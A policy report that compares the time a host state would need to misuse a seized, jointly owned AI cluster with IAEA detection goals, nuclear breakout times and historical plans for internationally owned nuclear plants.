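# How fast a seized AI cluster could be misused, compared with IAEA detection goals and nuclear breakout time

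## What seizure, breakout time and response time mean

When several states own a facility together, the host state, where the facility stands, can take it over. The other owners then have a limited time to act before the host uses the facility for the purpose they set out to prevent. This has long been a worry for nuclear plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that they stay civilian, and in 2004 its director general appointed an expert group to study jointly owned plants. The group's report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), describes a case in which the host expels the multinational staff, leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant without international control.

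People now have the same worry about AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that a group of mostly allied democracies build advanced AI together, with half of the data centres in the United States. Some of its safeguards address the danger that the US takes full control of the data centres once the project has succeeded.

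Nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and material accounts, depend on inspectors detecting a breach and governments responding before it succeeds. Judging whether they can do so requires an estimate of how long the breach would take. For an AI cluster, a large set of linked AI chips, that time is uncertain and may be very short.

### Enrichment plants and AI clusters

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share by feeding uranium hexafluoride gas into centrifuges that spin fast enough to separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. A single centrifuge achieves little, so the plant links many into cascades. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, power reactors typically run on uranium enriched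 to less than 5%, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90%.

The same centrifuges can make both reactor fuel and weapons-grade uranium. In *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016) analysed a large commercial plant that can fuel about 30 reactors. Such a plant performs 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year, the industry's standard measure of enrichment effort. In their idealised calculation, one bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium takes about 5 tonnes of separative work starting from natural uranium, but only 1.2 starting from uranium already enriched to 5%. A state can therefore legally do about three-quarters of the enrichment work for a bomb by stockpiling uranium at the level reactors use.

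An AI cluster produces no material that an inspector could weigh. The *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), written for Congress by the USCC, a US commission on relations with China, distinguishes between using chips to train a model and using them to run it, which engineers call inference. Training exposes a model to very large collections of text, images or other data until it has learned the patterns in them. For the leading models, training often takes more computation than any other stage. Inference applies the trained model to new tasks.

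Training produces a set of numbers, called the model weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. They can also fine-tune it (train it a little further for a particular purpose) without repeating the original training.

Model weights resemble a stock of enriched uranium in that the work of producing them has already been done. A host that seizes chips without weights has to train a model or bring one in from elsewhere, but if it finds weights on the site that it can read, it only has to run them.

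### The timing condition

Three lengths of time decide whether the partners can stop a breach. Let B be the time the breach needs to succeed, counted from its first step. Let D be the detection time, from that first step until the partners notice. Let R be the response time, from detection until a countermeasure takes effect. The partners can prevent the breach only if

D + R < B

The difference B − D is the response window, the time left to act after the alarm. The condition requires the response to fit within that window.

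Suppose a breach takes a year to complete, inspectors notice it after one month, and governments need another six months to agree on a countermeasure and put it in place. The countermeasure is then in place after seven months, five months before the host would finish. If the breach takes only three days, and detection and response take as long as before, the host finishes almost four weeks before inspectors notice anything.

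| Case | Breach needs (B) | Detection (D) | Response (R) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow breach | 12 months | 1 month | 6 months | Response comes 5 months early |
| Fast breach | 3 days | 1 month | 6 months | Response comes almost 7 months late |
| Fast breach, noticed at once | 3 days | None | 6 months | Response comes almost 6 months late |

Better inspection can shorten D, at best to zero. If R is longer than B, the partners will be too late even when D is zero, so they have to either respond faster or find a way to slow the breach down.

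The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a real example of the slow case. It limited the country's centrifuges and uranium stocks so that, for at least ten years, Iran would have needed a year or more to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb at its declared plants. Jon Wolfsthal, a former US National Security Council official quoted by the Congressional Research Service, later explained that the year was meant to allow time "to generate an international response".

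Such a response is slow because it involves so many parties. The 2005 expert group named four levels at which action might be necessary: the partners in the plant, the IAEA, the members of the treaty and the UN Security Council. The group wrote of "the 3 months necessary to do something about it", which is more a hope than a measurement, but it indicates the rough timescale diplomats had in mind.

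Breaches can be fast in uranium enrichment too. Goldston and colleagues estimated that their large plant could make 13 bombs' worth of weapons-grade uranium in three days, if the operator had fully rearranged it for that purpose and had a month's production of 5% uranium in store. The three days don't include re-piping the cascades or waiting for the gas to settle at its new levels. Re-piping takes time, which lengthens B, and a good monitoring system would look for it, which offers an early chance to shorten D. Goldston and colleagues offer the figures only as a rough guide, but the figures are enough to show that enrichment isn't always slow.

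The condition concerns prevention. A response that comes too late to stop a breach can still serve as punishment, and the expectation of punishment may deter a government from attempting a breach.

### Diversion and seizure

Whether detection or response matters more depends on how the breach starts. Diversion here means the secret removal of material, or the secret use of a facility, for a forbidden purpose. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) uses the word only for material and calls undeclared production at a declared plant "misuse". The concealment methods it lists include replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, falsifying shipping records, and borrowing material from another site during an inspection. A state can take a bomb's worth of material at once or remove small amounts over many months.

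Protection against diversion depends mostly on inspection, since nobody responds to a breach that nobody has noticed. Inspection for AI would work in much the same way. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage imagines inspectors who visit the largest data centres to make sure that chips are not going missing and that nobody is carrying model weights out on a thumb drive. Stolen weights are harder to detect than missing chips or uranium, which leave a gap in the accounts. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so an inspector who checks the stock will find it complete.

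Seizure is the open takeover of a jointly owned facility by one party, usually the host state. If the host sends the foreign engineers home and puts its own guards on the gate, the partners know within hours. The detection time D is then close to zero, so the condition reduces to R < B, meaning that the partners must be able to respond effectively before the host can misuse the cluster. More inspectors would add almost nothing at that point.

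Inspection in the years before a seizure still has some value, because B depends on what is at the site when the host takes it. A cluster that holds a finished model is closer to misuse than an empty one, just as an enrichment plant with a large store of 5% uranium is closer to a bomb than one that ships its product out promptly. Inspectors can check for this while they still have access. They may also catch a host that is secretly preparing, for instance by copying weights. In that case the breach began well before the takeover, and the partners have already lost part of their time to respond.

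When a cluster is seized, the partners learn who controls the building, but in the same hour they lose their view of what goes on inside it. Brundage describes a "last mile" problem of this kind in the case of Iran: governments broadly agreed on the facts of the nuclear programme, yet the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. A similar dispute after the seizure of a cluster would lengthen R, because some partners would want proof of misuse before they acted, and they could spend hours or weeks looking for it.

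### Where the clocks stop

"Breakout" is used in two ways, which causes some confusion. The 2005 expert group used it for seizure itself and listed it separately from diversion. In the debate over Iran, breakout time is the time from a state's decision to break the rules until it has enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. Breakout in this second sense need not involve partners or foreign staff.

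Breakout time ends well before the state has a usable weapon. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, it ends when the state has enough uranium hexafluoride gas for one bomb. The state still has to turn the gas into metal, shape the metal, surround it with explosives that compress it evenly, and assemble the device. According to the Congressional Research Service, US intelligence estimated at the time of the 2015 deal that this remaining work would take Iran about a year. It also assumed that Iran could do the work while the centrifuges were running, so the estimate for a complete weapon was also about one year, not two. Some writers use the term more broadly. Brundage, for example, counts breakout time until the state has the weapon.

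The IAEA uses a different measure, conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn a given nuclear material into the metal components of a bomb. It ranges from about a week to a year, depending on the material. The estimate assumes the state has already built all the necessary workshops, rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and made and tested the non-nuclear parts. It excludes the time needed to transport the material and complete the final assembly.

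The two measures overlap when a state starts from low-enriched uranium, because conversion then includes the further enrichment that breakout time counts. When the state already has weapons-grade material, breakout is complete and only conversion and assembly remain. So "nuclear breakout takes a year" and "a bomb is a week away" can both be true, of different countries or of the same country at different dates. Anyone comparing these times with AI has to specify which part of the process they mean.

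IAEA detection goals and nuclear breakout estimates both have an endpoint measured in kilograms. The IAEA calls it a significant quantity, the approximate amount of material from which a bomb cannot be ruled out. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, and analysts often use the same figure for breakout estimates, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* explains. The threshold is a convention, and the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, objects that one bomb does not make a deterrent. If Iran wanted to test one bomb and keep another, the breakout estimate would double, and a small arsenal would take several times as long. Both sides accept the significant quantity as the unit but disagree about how many a state needs.

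AI has no such unit. *AI breakout time*, a September 2026 proposal for an enforceable halt to AI development, considers and rejects several places where governments might draw the line: the abilities of today's best models, some defined dangerous ability, a maximum number of chips per owner, or a maximum amount of computation per training run. It instead measures the time left until an AI system could either take control from humans or enable people to carry out mass-casualty attacks. Another author could reasonably choose a different end point, such as a successful attack on a power grid, and get a different time from the same cluster. Tests of ability do not settle which end point to use. The USCC observes that there is no single global standard for such tests, and that a high score often overstates what a model can do in practice.

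It is also harder to tell how soon an AI project will produce a dangerous system, even for an inspector who knows exactly how far the project has come. *AI breakout time* argues that a better model helps researchers build its successor, whereas a stock of enriched uranium does not speed up production of the next kilogram. Going from 80% to 100% of the way may therefore take less time than going from 60% to 80%.

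For a seized cluster, the time to misuse replaces B. It runs from the seizure until the host first uses the cluster in a seriously harmful way. Its length depends on whether the host runs a model that is already there, alters it or trains a new one. Brundage writes that "we just don't know yet" how long misuse would take. He thinks it plausible that some specific but important change could take hours, minutes or even seconds, and also that the most dangerous activities could take months or more.

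## The IAEA's detection goals and the times behind them

The IAEA has been estimating the equivalent time for nuclear material, called conversion time, since the 1970s. It uses these estimates to decide how soon inspectors should notice if some of the material disappears.

### From "timely detection" to numbers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which entered into force in 1970, obliges member states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. That same year, a committee drafted the model for the agreements these states would sign with the agency, known as INFCIRC/153 after its document number. Jennekens (1988), then the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, describes the model in *IAEA safeguards* as the product of a prolonged effort by 53 member states to reach consensus.

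Under paragraph 28 of the model, the objective of safeguards is "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". The committee didn't define how much material was "significant" or how quickly detection had to happen to be "timely".

That job went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of outside experts that the IAEA established in 1975. According to Cochran's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (2005), SAGSI identified four terms that needed numerical values: the significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm. It submitted its estimates to the IAEA in 1977, describing them as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the IAEA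 accepted them as such.

The numbers were partly a matter of policy. The IAEA acknowledged in an early-1980s account of its safeguards that nobody could derive them from physics or engineering alone. SAGSI started from conversion time, and on its advice the agency set detection times of the same order of magnitude, meaning within a factor of one to three. From the start, then, the rule allowed inspectors to take longer than the state. If a state could make the components in ten days, a detection time of 30 days was still acceptable.

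### Quantities, conversion times and goals

The IAEA classifies nuclear material by how much processing it needs before it can be used in a bomb. Direct-use material, which needs no further enrichment or time in a reactor, consists of plutonium, highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) and uranium-233, an isotope that reactors can make from thorium. The agency calls these materials irradiated when they are in used reactor fuel, which is so radioactive that a state needs more time and effort to extract them. All other nuclear material, including low-enriched and natural uranium, is indirect-use material.

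The table gives the values in the IAEA's safeguards glossary of 2001.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 or 8 kg of uranium-233 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as unirradiated oxides, other compounds, mixtures or scrap | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
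| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium); 20 tonnes of thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

Pure compounds tend towards the one-week end of their range, and mixtures and scrap towards the three-week end.

A significant quantity includes the material unavoidably lost in making the components. The figures of 8 kg and 25 kg go back at least to a United Nations report of 1967. Cochran, then at the Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, considered them about eight times too high. The group estimated that a state with modest technical skill could make a 20-kiloton bomb, somewhat more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima, with 6 kg of plutonium, and that a highly skilled state could do so with 3 kg.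 The IAEA had conceded in its early account that sophisticated techniques could reduce the amount, but it regarded them as special cases because only states that already had nuclear weapons had access to them.

The figure for indirect-use uranium is especially coarse, because the IAEA counts either 10 tonnes of natural uranium or 75 kg of uranium-235 in 20% enriched uranium as one significant quantity. According to Cochran, a plant that leaves a lot of uranium-235 in its waste needs about 11 tonnes of natural uranium to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, which is close to the IAEA's 10 tonnes. But 75 kg of uranium-235 in 20% enriched uranium would yield enough for three bombs.

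The IAEA's conversion times are for a state that has everything ready except the nuclear material. This is very pessimistic for many countries, but the agency assumes it because inspectors can't normally rule out a hidden workshop.

Cochran checked the shortest estimate, 7–10 days, against the history of Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The bomb's other parts were ready before the last of its uranium, as the IAEA assumes. From production and shipment dates, Cochran calculated that Los Alamos made the final uranium components in nine days or less. A modern design would need only one or two such components, so the estimate seemed reasonable to Cochran.

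### How the goals set the inspection calendar

The detection goals determine how often inspectors check a site. They target abrupt diversion, in which a state removes a significant quantity within a short time. To detect such a removal within a month, inspectors have to verify the stock about every month. They must check spent fuel every three months and low-enriched uranium once a year. The agency relies on a full stocktake, normally once a year, to detect gradual diversion, because a state that takes a little at a time needs many months to collect enough for a bomb.

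A detection goal is a limit on the delay, so detection can come sooner. If inspectors visit once a month and always notice a loss, a diversion on a random day would go undetected for about two weeks on average. But a government that knows the schedule would act just after a visit and gain almost the full month.

A store of sealed containers is fairly easy to check every month, but a plant that processes plutonium as liquids and powders is much harder, because a proper stocktake means stopping production and cleaning out the equipment. In the early 1980s, the IAEA calculated that if inspectors relied on full stocktakes alone, meeting a detection time of 7–10 days would leave such a plant no time to produce anything. It considered four stocktakes a year the practical maximum and noted that most operators were reluctant to accept more than one or two.

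The agency therefore filled the gaps with other methods. Inspectors sealed containers that were not in use, took partial inventories while plants were running, and stayed on site continuously at some larger plants. Cameras photographed spent fuel ponds at short intervals, and inspectors reviewed the film every two to three months. With these methods, the agency aimed to detect a loss of plutonium or highly enriched uranium within two to three weeks, though by 2001 the goal was one month.

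Reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel, remained difficult to verify. *Meeting Timeliness Requirements in Reprocessing Plants* (Islam, Johnson and Sellinschegg) reports that established procedures make it relatively simple to verify the used-fuel pond and the plutonium store, but that the sections where material flows need methods designed for each plant.

Frequent visits are of little use if the measurements are too imprecise to reveal a loss. SAGSI recommended a 90–95% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity, with false alarms in fewer than 5% of cases. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, write that the agency conceded it could not meet this standard and adopted a looser one based on what its instruments could detect. They estimate that at a reprocessing plant handling 800 tonnes of spent fuel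 a year, the smallest loss that material accounting could be expected to reveal is 246 kg of plutonium, or more than 30 significant quantities. Seals and cameras partly compensate, but pipes, valves and tanks make them impractical in many parts of the plant.

The visits are also expensive. Bragin, Carlson and colleagues at Australia's safeguards office calculated that in 1997 the inspections between annual stocktakes cost the IAEA two and a half times as much as the stocktakes. According to Cochran, limited resources and resistance from member states kept the number of inspections below what the goals called for.

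### What became of the fixed goals

The IAEA has since moved away from applying the same deadlines to every country. The change began in the 1990s, after it found that some countries with full safeguards agreements had been doing nuclear work at secret sites. In 1997 its Board of Governors approved a model for an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. If a country has an additional protocol and inspectors find no sign of secret activities, the IAEA can conclude that all of the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It calls this the broader conclusion and first drew one in 1999.

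The short conversion times assume that a country already has a hidden workshop. The broader conclusion means it probably doesn't, so it would have to build one before it could use stolen material, and inspectors have longer to notice the theft. The 2001 glossary already allowed longer detection goals for such countries. In an example from the Nuclear Policy 101 slides (2025), routine inspections of a light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, fall from four a year to one.

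*Examining Inspection Frequency under the State-Level Concept* (Jarman, Schanfein and Otto, 2018) proposes a more systematic way to decide how far the goals could be relaxed. Its method adds together the time a state would need to obtain the material and the time it would need to acquire and use the ability to build a weapon. The paper applies this method to imaginary countries, ranging from one with only a research reactor to one with a complete nuclear fuel industry.

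The IAEA now develops a separate plan for each state, based on six factors, including the country's nuclear industry, its legal agreements and its cooperation with inspectors. For states with full safeguards agreements, analysts map the plausible routes to a bomb's worth of metal. For example, a state might divert spent fuel, secretly reprocess it at a declared plant and convert the plutonium to metal at a hidden site. For each step that inspectors should be able to detect, the agency sets a target, such as a certain probability of detecting the loss of one significant quantity within a given period.

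The definition of detection time reflects this change. In 2001, it was the maximum time that could pass between a diversion and its discovery. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines it as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the route to a bomb, for instance the time from the diversion to the end of the route. In the timing condition, the old definition limits D, the time inspectors take, while the new one is close to B, the time the state needs.

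Significant quantities and conversion times are the same in both glossaries. The 2022 edition drops the entry that listed the goals of one month, three months and one year, although its entry on inspection frequency still refers to "timeliness detection goals". The fixed goals therefore no longer have a general role, but the older criteria from which the agency derived its inspection schedules are still the main basis for planning in states that don't yet have a plan of their own.

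Outsiders now find it harder to tell which deadline applies to a particular country, because the state plans are internal documents. Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA safeguards, complained in the Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *A Return to Transparent Safeguards Reporting* (2017) that the agency's annual safeguards report was giving less information about whether inspectors had met their goals. He noted that the agency's guidelines still required minimum standards for quantity and timeliness.

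Kuperman and colleagues have doubts about relaxing inspections at all. Relaxing them depends on high confidence that the IAEA would find every secret plant in a country and that the country could not send its material abroad for processing. They consider both assumptions questionable.

### Cochran's criticism

Cochran's main objection is to the one-month detection goal for plutonium and highly enriched uranium outside irradiated fuel. If a state can turn the metal into bomb components in 7–10 days, it could finish about three weeks before the IAEA detects the diversion, even if the agency meets its goal. Cochran found the mismatch "puzzling" and recommended setting each goal at the lower end of the corresponding conversion time.

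Cochran argues that even a month, let alone ten days, is too short for diplomatic pressure to stop a state from making a weapon. The components would be ready before the IAEA's staff could finish their report to the Board, and before the Board could finish its report to the UN Security Council.

*The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) sets out the steps that follow the discovery of a breach. Inspectors report to the director general, who reports to the Board. If the Board agrees that a breach has occurred, it calls on the state to correct it and informs all member states, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. Only the Security Council can impose binding sanctions or authorise force. The IAEA's statute allows the state "a reasonable time" to correct the breach before the Board may cut off assistance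 and demand the return of supplied material.

None of the detection goals includes time for these steps. The 2001 rule sets detection time roughly equal to conversion time, which leaves no time for a response. A shorter goal would allow earlier detection, but for metal the response window could never exceed ten days.

Cochran also doubts some of the longer conversion times. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, estimated that a state could build a simple reprocessing plant in four to six months and extract its first 10 kg of plutonium about a week after the plant started up. A state that already has a declared reprocessing plant could remove separated plutonium from it a little at a time, in amounts too small to show up in the accounts, and so might not need to divert any spent fuel. Cochran argues that the relevant conversion time for such a state is a few weeks, not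 1–3 months.

For low-enriched uranium, conversion time depends on the state's enrichment capacity, either in a secret plant or in a commercial centrifuge plant it takes over. A state that starts from fresh reactor fuel and tolerates a lot of waste can reach weapons grade with less than a fifth of the enrichment work needed from natural uranium. Cochran estimates that conversion could take weeks to months with a small secret plant.

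Cochran concludes that better inspection can't solve the problem, and that states without nuclear weapons should not be allowed to hold a significant quantity of unirradiated direct-use material, have enrichment plants, or reprocess fuel even on a small scale.

### The case for the goals

Defenders of the system point out that the IAEA used the goals to decide where inspectors should go and how often, not to guarantee warning, and that it expected to replace them as it gained experience. Bragin and colleagues stress that the goals were provisional and that inspectors were never meant to apply them mechanically. They would base inspection frequency on a wider range of factors, such as how much material a site holds and whether remote monitoring is in place. This could mean fewer inspections at many sites, which is almost the opposite of Cochran's conclusion.

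A more substantial reply is that a government that expects to be caught within weeks may decide not to divert anything, even if it could finish the components first. In the early 1980s the IAEA thought abrupt diversion unlikely because the state would know that inspectors would discover the loss by the next stocktake. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also had the easier option of legally withdrawing with three months' notice and removing its nuclear material from safeguards under the treaty.

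The agency accepted this consequence. It wrote that the risk of detection should be high enough that a state determined to have nuclear weapons would prefer another route, such as leaving the treaty, to secret diversion. Leaving would attract attention at once and might bring severe penalties. But safeguards that work this way turn a secret breach into an open one, which the partners in a jointly owned plant would still have to deal with.

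The IAEA's member states disagreed about how much safeguards should emphasise deterrence. Jennekens describes a long dispute between those who saw safeguards as a way to catch cheats and those who saw them as something like a financial audit, which lets an honest state prove its honesty. Some governments took offence when inspectors planned for scenarios in which those governments cheated. Jennekens preferred the audit view but thought the choice made little practical difference, because verification rigorous enough to reassure other countries would also deter diversion.

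In *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards*, Jennekens and Lovett (1989) report that experts still disagreed about how to define timely detection of a diversion, how quickly inspectors needed to detect one, and whether faster detection was worth more than the ability to detect smaller losses.

Deterrence also depends on what happens after detection. The IAEA acknowledged in its early account that detection might not worry a state that expected no effective sanctions. It described the League of Nations' sanctions against Italy in 1936 and the UN's against Southern Rhodesia in 1968 as not very effective, and observed that governments are very reluctant to commit in advance to particular penalties. The agency still lists deterrence as an objective in its 2022 glossary, but calls it essentially impossible to quantify.

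Deterrence is a good reason to keep inspecting even when an alarm would come too late, but it doesn't refute Cochran's point about prevention. If deterrence fails and a state diverts plutonium metal, the IAEA could meet its one-month goal and still alert other governments only after the state has made the components.

### How much warning each material leaves

How much warning governments get depends on how soon inspectors notice a diversion. If inspectors notice at once, governments have the whole conversion time to respond: 7–10 days for metal, 1–3 weeks for unirradiated compounds, 1–3 months for spent fuel and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium. Transport and final assembly would add some time, and a state that had not prepared workshops in advance would need longer.

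For spent fuel, the three-month deadline equals the longest assumed conversion time. If detection comes only at the deadline, even a state working at the slowest assumed pace would have finished, and one working at the fastest would have finished two months earlier. For low-enriched uranium, the fastest state would have finished nine months earlier. Detection halfway to the deadline would leave governments six weeks for spent fuel and six months for low-enriched uranium if the state worked at the slowest assumed pace, but no time if it worked at the fastest.

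The common claim that safeguards provide months of warning is therefore reasonable for low-enriched uranium and spent fuel, as long as inspectors detect the diversion early and the state has no enrichment or reprocessing plant it could quickly use to make weapons-usable material. The claim is wrong for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, including the stock in Iran that inspectors have been unable to verify, because even immediate detection would give governments only one to three weeks before a well-prepared state had its bomb components.

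## Plans for internationally owned nuclear plants and the risk of seizure

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its officials knew this would not last. The secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study international control, and it recruited five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues proposed that an international agency should own every plant that could make bomb material. But each plant would have to be in some country, and that country might seize it.

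### The 1946 plan

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international agency, the Atomic Development Authority, that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the mines and refineries, and operate all the reactors and separation plants that could produce material for bombs. Countries could still do research and, in time, run power reactors, using fuel leased from the Authority.

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* favored international ownership of nuclear plants over inspection because its consultants doubted that inspectors could stop a government that ran the plants itself from using them to make weapons. An inspector at a national uranium mine has to work out what the government intends to do with the uranium. If only the international Authority may mine uranium, the report argued, any other mine is a warning sign, or "red light", whatever its purpose.

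The Acheson-Lilienthal Report says the Authority could not be expected to defend its plants against the country around them, and that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". But a seizure would be "a clear signal of warlike intent" to other governments. The Authority's charter would include a plan for spreading its plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized the plants on its territory, others could take over the plants on theirs.

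With this response, the other countries only have to keep up with the host, rather than stop it before it finishes, as the timing condition requires. Because a seizure is visible at once, they can start almost as early as the host does. The likely result is several countries racing to build bombs. Spreading the plants therefore protects countries against sudden defeat but doesn't keep the world free of nuclear weapons.

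The balance would also have protected only countries with plants to take over. The consultants were thinking mainly of the major powers, and a small country without a plant would have had to rely on an ally. Even among the major powers, the balance would have taken years to build. Throughout that time there would be plants in the United States. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants assured American readers that this would leave the country in "a favorable position" if the plan broke down, but they recognised that other governments might find it less reassuring.

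### The estimate of a year

*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* estimated that after a seizure a country would need "a year or more" to produce enough atomic weapons to significantly influence the outcome of a war. Modern breakout estimates measure the time to a much earlier point, and a first bomb would presumably have taken less time than the report's estimate.

The estimate also depended on what the country found in the plants. The consultants wanted the Authority to choose designs that were hard to misuse, to keep stocks of bomb material as small as economics and engineering allowed, and to "denature" them where it could. Denaturing means mixing the isotope that makes a bomb work with another isotope of the same element. Chemical methods can't separate the two, so recovering the original material requires an isotope separation plant like those at Oak Ridge, which enriched the uranium for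 the Hiroshima bomb.

The proposal caused some public confusion, partly because the technical details were secret. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, gathered a group of its leading scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Hans Bethe, and the State Department released their statement in April 1946. The scientists estimated that it would take one to three years to build separation plants and process enough denatured material for a significant number of bombs. If the plants were already built and ready to run, they expected significant bomb production within "some months". They warned that denaturing could not be relied on to delay production by as much as a year without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed.

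Under the consultants' plan, however, the Authority would build separation plants. A country that seized both a plant and a stock of denatured uranium might have needed only months, so the estimate of a year may have been optimistic even for 1946 technology.

Another assumption that later failed was that plutonium, like uranium, could be denatured. The consultants were probably relying on plutonium-240, an isotope that builds up when fuel stays in a reactor for a long time. It releases stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early and weaken the explosion. But even a badly timed explosion in a bomb like the one the United States tested in July 1945 would have had the force of about 1,000 tonnes of TNT, and weapon designers later found ways around the problem. In 1976 the US government briefed senior nuclear officials from several countries to correct the belief that plutonium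 from ordinary power reactors was useless for bombs.

The consultants also believed that a secret weapons programme large enough to pose a threat "should be impossible to hide". That was reasonable when enrichment required enormous factories. But Union Carbide, a contractor to the US Atomic Energy Commission, later concluded in a secret study that it would not be too difficult to build a small hidden centrifuge plant for a few weapons. The National Security Archive has since published the study. Marvin Miller, a nuclear specialist whose analysis Cochran quotes, estimated that a plant able to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb a year would need less than 100 kilowatts of power and about 500 square metres of floor, a little more than a basketball court.

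A host could also seize low-enriched uranium from a joint plant and finish enriching it at a hidden plant, where its former partners would find it hard to interfere.

Nobody tested the plan. The United States proposed a version of it to the United Nations as the Baruch plan, but according to *The Baruch Plan*, a 1972 study for the US Congress, the attempt failed and a nuclear arms race followed.

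### Why centrifuges shortened the time

For decades, the main way to enrich uranium on a large scale was gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium hexafluoride through porous barriers. Each barrier separates the isotopes so slightly that a diffusion plant needs more than 1,000 stages in a row to make reactor fuel, while a centrifuge plant needs about 10 to 30. Centrifuges have since become the main method, as Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* describes.

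The number of stages affects how quickly a host could convert a seized plant. When operators start a plant or change what it makes, the gas has to pass through all the stages before the plant reaches full production. Miller estimated that this takes months in a diffusion plant, which holds a great deal of gas. A centrifuge plant holds far less, so it takes only hours.

Miller described a state that takes over a declared centrifuge plant under IAEA safeguards and reconfigures it to make weapons-grade uranium. How difficult this is depends on the plant's layout. Plants built by Urenco, the European enrichment company, contain many separate cascades running in parallel, and the state would have to feed the product of some into others. Russian plants work as one large cascade, and their operators can change the enrichment level from the control room.

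The hours in Miller's account cover only the time the gas takes to settle. The host still has to rearrange the plant, enrich the uranium and turn it into metal components, which is why Cochran estimated weeks to months for the whole process. Even so, the move from diffusion to centrifuges undermined one of the protections available in 1946. A host that seized a diffusion plant making reactor fuel would have had to wait months for it to settle, whatever its engineers did. With centrifuges, the delay depends mostly on how quickly the engineers can rearrange the plant.

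### A jointly owned plant at Natanz

Western governments wanted Iran to give up enrichment, and Iran refused. In 2005 John Thomson and Geoffrey Forden, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, revived international ownership as a way to settle the dispute. Thomson was a retired British diplomat, and Forden had worked for the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements* (2006) took up an option that the IAEA's expert group had examined the year before: a plant on Iranian soil that Iran and Western governments would own and run together.

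*Multilateral Enrichment in Iran Is An Investment in Nonproliferation*, published in The Forward in September 2006, describes a plan for a multinational partnership to enrich uranium in Iran. Iran, France, Germany and Britain would be the first shareholders. Iran would lease all its enrichment equipment to the partnership and promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else. Non-Iranians would make up most of every shift and hold key management posts. The partnership would start with Iran's own inefficient P1 centrifuges and replace them in batches over seven years or more with about 50,000 leased Urenco machines. Opaque casings would hide the sensitive parts of each side's centrifuges from the other.

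With foreign engineers in the plant around the clock, Iran would find it hard to divert uranium secretly. The engineers would offer much less protection against seizure, since Iran could send them home. Thomson and Forden therefore wanted self-destruct mechanisms in the Urenco centrifuges.

*Forden and Thomson in JIR* (Lewis, 2006) quotes Forden and Thomson's explanation of how the centrifuges might disable themselves. If anyone stopped them to modify the plant for weapons-grade uranium, stopping them would wreck a part that was extremely difficult to make. Iran would then need many years of development before it could use the machines. The purpose was to deny the host a quick route to a bomb, and so remove much of its reason to seize the plant. Because stopping the machines would itself cause the damage, the partners would not have to agree on a response or send a command, as they would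 with most shut-off switches proposed for AI clusters.

Lewis pointed out that giving Iran access to centrifuges about 50 times as powerful as its own, one of the plan's most controversial features, also worked as a safeguard because Iran would find them harder to repair. But if the mechanism failed, Iran would have a far larger plant than it could have built itself.

### How long a seized plant would take

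In *The Iranian nuclear crisis* (2007), Thomson wrote that after seizing a large modern plant, Iran should in principle be able to make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb "in a matter of months". He thought a small pilot plant of the kind others were proposing, with no more than about 820 P1 centrifuges, posed roughly the same risk. Iran would learn to use centrifuges there and could then expand the plant almost as fast as it could make more.

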